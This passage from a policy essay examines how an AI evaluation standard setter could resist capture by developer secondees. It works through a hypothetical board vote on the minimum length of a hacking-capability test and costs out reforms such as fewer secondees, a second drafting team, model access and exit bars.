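In the longer term, a standard setter could train its own people. It could recruit statisticians and security specialists from universities, teach them elicitation on models with downloadable weights, then have them test frontier models before promoting them to senior posts. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors with several levels and specialities, and universities could teach toward it. Recruits trained this way would never have learned a developer's schedule. But they would take years to become senior, and their first teachers would mostly come from developers or METR. If everyone took the same course, they would also all learn its mistakes.

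### An illustration: seven members and 40 staff

A hypothetical board has seven full-time members, at most two of whom may be former developer staff. Thirty of its 40 technical staff are on secondment from developers, which continue to pay them.

The board has to set a minimum length for a test of hacking ability, and the right answer is six weeks. On their own, the two former developer staff would choose three and four weeks, and the others would choose five, six, seven, eight and nine. The middle choice is six, so the board would reach the right answer by majority vote if members could propose any length.

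But the members vote on a paper from the staff. The staff who write it are used to two-week tests, so they offer one, two or three weeks and explain that anything longer would delay launches. Every member prefers three weeks to the shorter options, so it passes unanimously. It would still pass unanimously if the two members who used to work for developers were replaced by outsiders who wanted eight weeks. A member could propose six weeks but would need evidence that it was practicable, and the staff who wrote the paper are best able to provide that evidence.

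The cap on the board has no effect here because the staff narrowed the choice before any board member saw it. If the director picked drafting teams of four at random, secondees would hold at least three places 74% of the time. They would do so even more often on elicitation, since that work would go to whoever knew most about it.

The obvious first change is to cut the secondees from 30 to eight, which lowers the chance that they hold three places on a random team to about 2%. At the salaries used earlier for a drafting office, replacing the other 22 with eight experienced evaluators and 14 statisticians, lawyers and security specialists costs $12.2 million a year. The posts could take a year to fill. Some of the new evaluators will also have worked for developers and will bring the same habits, but they won't have a job waiting for them there.

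The second change is to have two papers. Permanent staff write the main one, and secondees comment on it in writing. For the most important clauses, a separate team of one evaluator and three other specialists writes a second paper with its own options, without seeing the first. If the team offers four, six or eight weeks as the options, six wins the vote. The team costs $1.9 million a year and adds some weeks to the work on each of these clauses.

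A board that could make only one change should choose the second paper, which needs four people instead of 22. It would be fragile on its own, because the team's only evaluator might leave or be wrong.

The third change is a right to test models. Each permanent evaluator would spend three months a year testing, because otherwise their knowledge would fade and they would go back to asking the secondees. The testing takes a quarter of their drafting time and costs perhaps $3 million in computing. Finally, the board pays departing evaluators through a six-month exit bar, which costs $1.5 million a year if three leave each year.

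| Change | Money per year | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight secondees instead of 30 | $12.2 million | Up to a year of vacancies, less recent knowledge |
| A second team for important clauses | $1.9 million | Some weeks' delay for each clause |
| Model access and regular testing | $3 million | A quarter of the evaluators' drafting time |
| Paid six-month exit bar | $1.5 million | Some candidates refuse the job |
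| **Total** | **$18.6 million** | |

The total is more than CAISI's 2026 funding, even on the higher estimate. It is also roughly what the board was saving by letting developers supply its staff.

Once the members have a real choice, the board's composition matters. If a ban on former developer staff replaced the two on the board with outsiders who wanted eight weeks, the board would choose eight, two weeks more than necessary. The cap of two is therefore useful in the redesigned body, and better than a ban.

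### Which body could adopt which rules

US law already bars senior officials from lobbying their former agencies for a year, and very senior ones from lobbying the executive branch for two years, according to Public Citizen's *Slowing the Federal Revolving Door*. A foundation would have to write an exit bar into its contracts, and a court might refuse to enforce one that kept a person out of work. The table shows what a government office, a standards committee and a foundation could each do without a new law or a change in its basic rules. The last column assumes a foundation with the FASB's structure.

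| Rule | Government office such as CAISI | Committee such as JTC 21 | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, no other employer | Yes | No, experts keep their jobs | Yes |
| Sale of shares | Yes, or recusal | No | Yes |
| Cooling-off on entry | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cooling-off on exit | Already law for senior officials | No | By contract, if courts allow |
| Limits on secondments | Yes | No, company experts are all on loan | Yes |
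| Caps on seats | No board to cap | Only if national bodies agree | Yes |
| Recusal | Already law | No, too few would be left | Yes |
| Pay near industry levels | No | No, it pays nobody | Yes, with enough money |
| Guaranteed model access | Only in the EU | No | No |
| Published dissents | No, one director decides | Not while experts stay anonymous | Yes |
| Own training and career path | Partly, if jobs become more secure | No staff to train | Yes, over several years |

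A committee that adopted almost any of these rules would no longer be a committee of volunteers. Its best protection is a first draft written by someone outside the committee. An American government office has the strongest rules on money and later jobs, but it cannot pay enough, and CAISI's recent directors have not held the job long enough to build a permanent staff.

A foundation could adopt nearly all of these rules, but only a legislature or regulator could guarantee its evaluators access to models. Without that guarantee, they would have to practise on models that developers chose to share, and a developer that disliked a draft standard could stop sharing.
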